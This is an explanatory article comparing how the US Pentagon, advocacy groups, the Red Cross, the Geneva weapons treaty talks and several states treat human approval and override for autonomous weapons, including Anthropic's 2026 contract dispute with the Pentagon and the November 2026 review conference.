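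The White House memorandum gives some indication of what the update might contain. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. This is what an operator does under a red-light arrangement. But the definition applies to all AI used for national security, so it does not show that the Pentagon will stop requiring approval for particular weapons.

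US military doctrine is moving in the same direction. The Pentagon revised its targeting guidance in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the guidance, the Pentagon envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the person monitoring can stop the action, this is a red-light arrangement. According to the guidance, the speed of future warfare may also require completely autonomous systems.

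A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is consistent with the guidance, because the official was describing the present and the passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting. The guidance also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines without providing any.

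Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating its definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS wants to treat the kill chain, including the software that runs it, as a weapon system. The current directive covers only weapons, so it may not apply to software that just recommends targets. A wider definition could let reviewers examine how software nominates targets, which is where automation bias begins.

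### The proposal for a five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react quickly. The proposal is another matching rule, with a stricter default than the directive's and a similar exception for defence.

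ARI gives two main reasons. The first is that operators rubber-stamp the machine's choice if they don't have a few seconds to think. The second is that modern weapons need more supervision than older ones such as Aegis and Patriot, whose fixed rules engineers can trace. In unfamiliar surroundings, software that learns from examples can report high confidence in wrong answers. ARI warns, for instance, that a model trained on aerial images of Houston would not perform well in Russia or Germany.

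Five seconds is half the time the operator in the earlier ship example needed just to react. The rule would also make no difference to the drone hunting rocket launchers, which already has a 26-second veto window. It would mainly affect offensive weapons that strike almost at once, such as the drone in Smith's example that enters a room ahead of soldiers. Commanders using these weapons would also have the strongest reasons to ask for a waiver.

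A minimum time also doesn't settle what the weapon does when that time runs out. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which suggests that the weapon should wait for a human. But a law that required only a five-second window could allow a weapon to attack in the sixth second because nobody had objected. To ensure a green-light arrangement, Congress would have to specify that the weapon must not fire if no human responds.

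ARI's second proposal, which may do more for operators, would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses before the Pentagon awarded a contract. This documentation could warn a commander against using a weapon in a place it was not trained for, though it would not give anyone more time to decide.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has also endorsed rules on AI and autonomous weapons. To become law, they would still need to pass both chambers of Congress and get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

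### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to set limits by contract. In 2026 the Pentagon moved to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. Arms Control Today describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March.

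The dispute was not about whether the military could use AI to help choose targets. ARI cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran through the Maven Smart System, which leaves the decision to people.

Whether Anthropic's safeguards would have required human approval depends on what "fully autonomous" means. They would have allowed a red-light arrangement if the term covers only weapons that nobody supervises, but required a green-light one if it covers any weapon that can attack without approval. Under either meaning, the contract would have been stricter than the directive, which lets senior officials permit even a weapon that nobody supervises. An "any lawful use" term would leave the choice of arrangement to the government.

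The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, though agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), describes the order somewhat more broadly, as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. One of the memorandum's policies is that no company should be able to block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier could therefore hardly enforce a green-light rule by building in a lock that only it could open.

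### The Red Cross's position

In May 2021 the Red Cross recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force against people.

For the remaining weapons, it asked states to combine four kinds of limits:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.
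- **Scale:** how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how much force it applies, so that people can still make judgements about a specific attack.
- **Situations:** for example, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Human-machine interaction:** effective supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The first limit excludes objects that become military targets only because of how someone uses them. A house may be a lawful target while fighters are shooting from it, but a weapon would have to detect that use and when it ended, which is harder than identifying a tank.

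In effect, the Red Cross accepts a red-light arrangement for some attacks on objects but rejects it for attacks on people. It does not require a human to approve every attack on a radar in an empty desert, but it expects the supervisor to have enough time to intervene. A six-second response would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, even on a ship in the open sea, unless the crew's ability to switch the system on and off counts as timely intervention. The American exemption similarly favors material targets but includes no condition about civilians.

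In November 2026, the Red Cross repeated its call for both prohibitions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

### The draft rules in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

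The early texts left states free to choose how humans should be involved. Under principles that the treaty's members endorsed in 2019, people may interact with weapons in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. In 2023 the treaty's expert group added measures that states should take when necessary, including operator training and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. A weapon could meet all of these requirements without an "approve" button or an override.

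The group's draft of May 2025 went further by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict others. The phrase "context-appropriate" allows different arrangements for a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town, but it does not specify which of them needs approval. One state could insist that an operator be able to intervene during the attack, while another could argue that a commander had exercised enough judgement and control before launch.

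Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that by the November 2026 review conference, the group had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled whether it would be binding. Wording that all 128 members can accept is likely to allow both human approval and override, because some members oppose any binding rules.

### What the review conference decided

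The conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate such a treaty.

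Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 states wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled earlier in the week because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

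Support is broader outside the consensus system. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside that system, as states did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. It could set stricter rules on approval but would not bind states that didn't join.

### How national positions differ

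Britain uses almost the same language as the Geneva draft. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision or control through the limits that people set on the weapon's operation. Britain therefore treats control before launch as a possible substitute for an override.

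China has called for a ban but defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working stop command would lack at least one of these features. China also says that humans must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time. This requires an override but not approval, and it sets no minimum veto window.

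Russia agrees that humans should retain control, but says that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form control takes. It considers direct control only one option, so a Russian commander could satisfy the policy by limiting a drone's targets and flight time, even if no operator could approve or stop its attacks.

Military need does not determine a state's position. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the states that support or are open to a new protocol, even though Ukraine is at war and could benefit from drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

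None of the positions in the table requires a human to approve every autonomous weapon's attack in every context.

| Who | Where approval is required | Where an override is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| American directive | No general requirement | Defence against materiel targets without senior review; other uses with senior permission, which may also cover off-the-loop weapons |
| ARI's proposal | Apparently the default for lethal force, with at least five seconds to decide | Fast defensive systems, and cases where a commander grants a waiver |
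| Red Cross, 2021 | Does not ask for approval as such, but would ban autonomous attacks on people even with an override | Attacks on military objects, under limits on time, area and the presence of civilians |
| Geneva draft, May 2025 | Depends on the context, with no list of cases | Depends on the context, with no list of cases |
| Britain | No general requirement | Wherever it suits the context; limits set before launch may also be enough |
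| China | No general requirement | Weapons that humans can suspend at any time |
| Russia | Each state decides | Each state decides; limits set before launch may also be enough |
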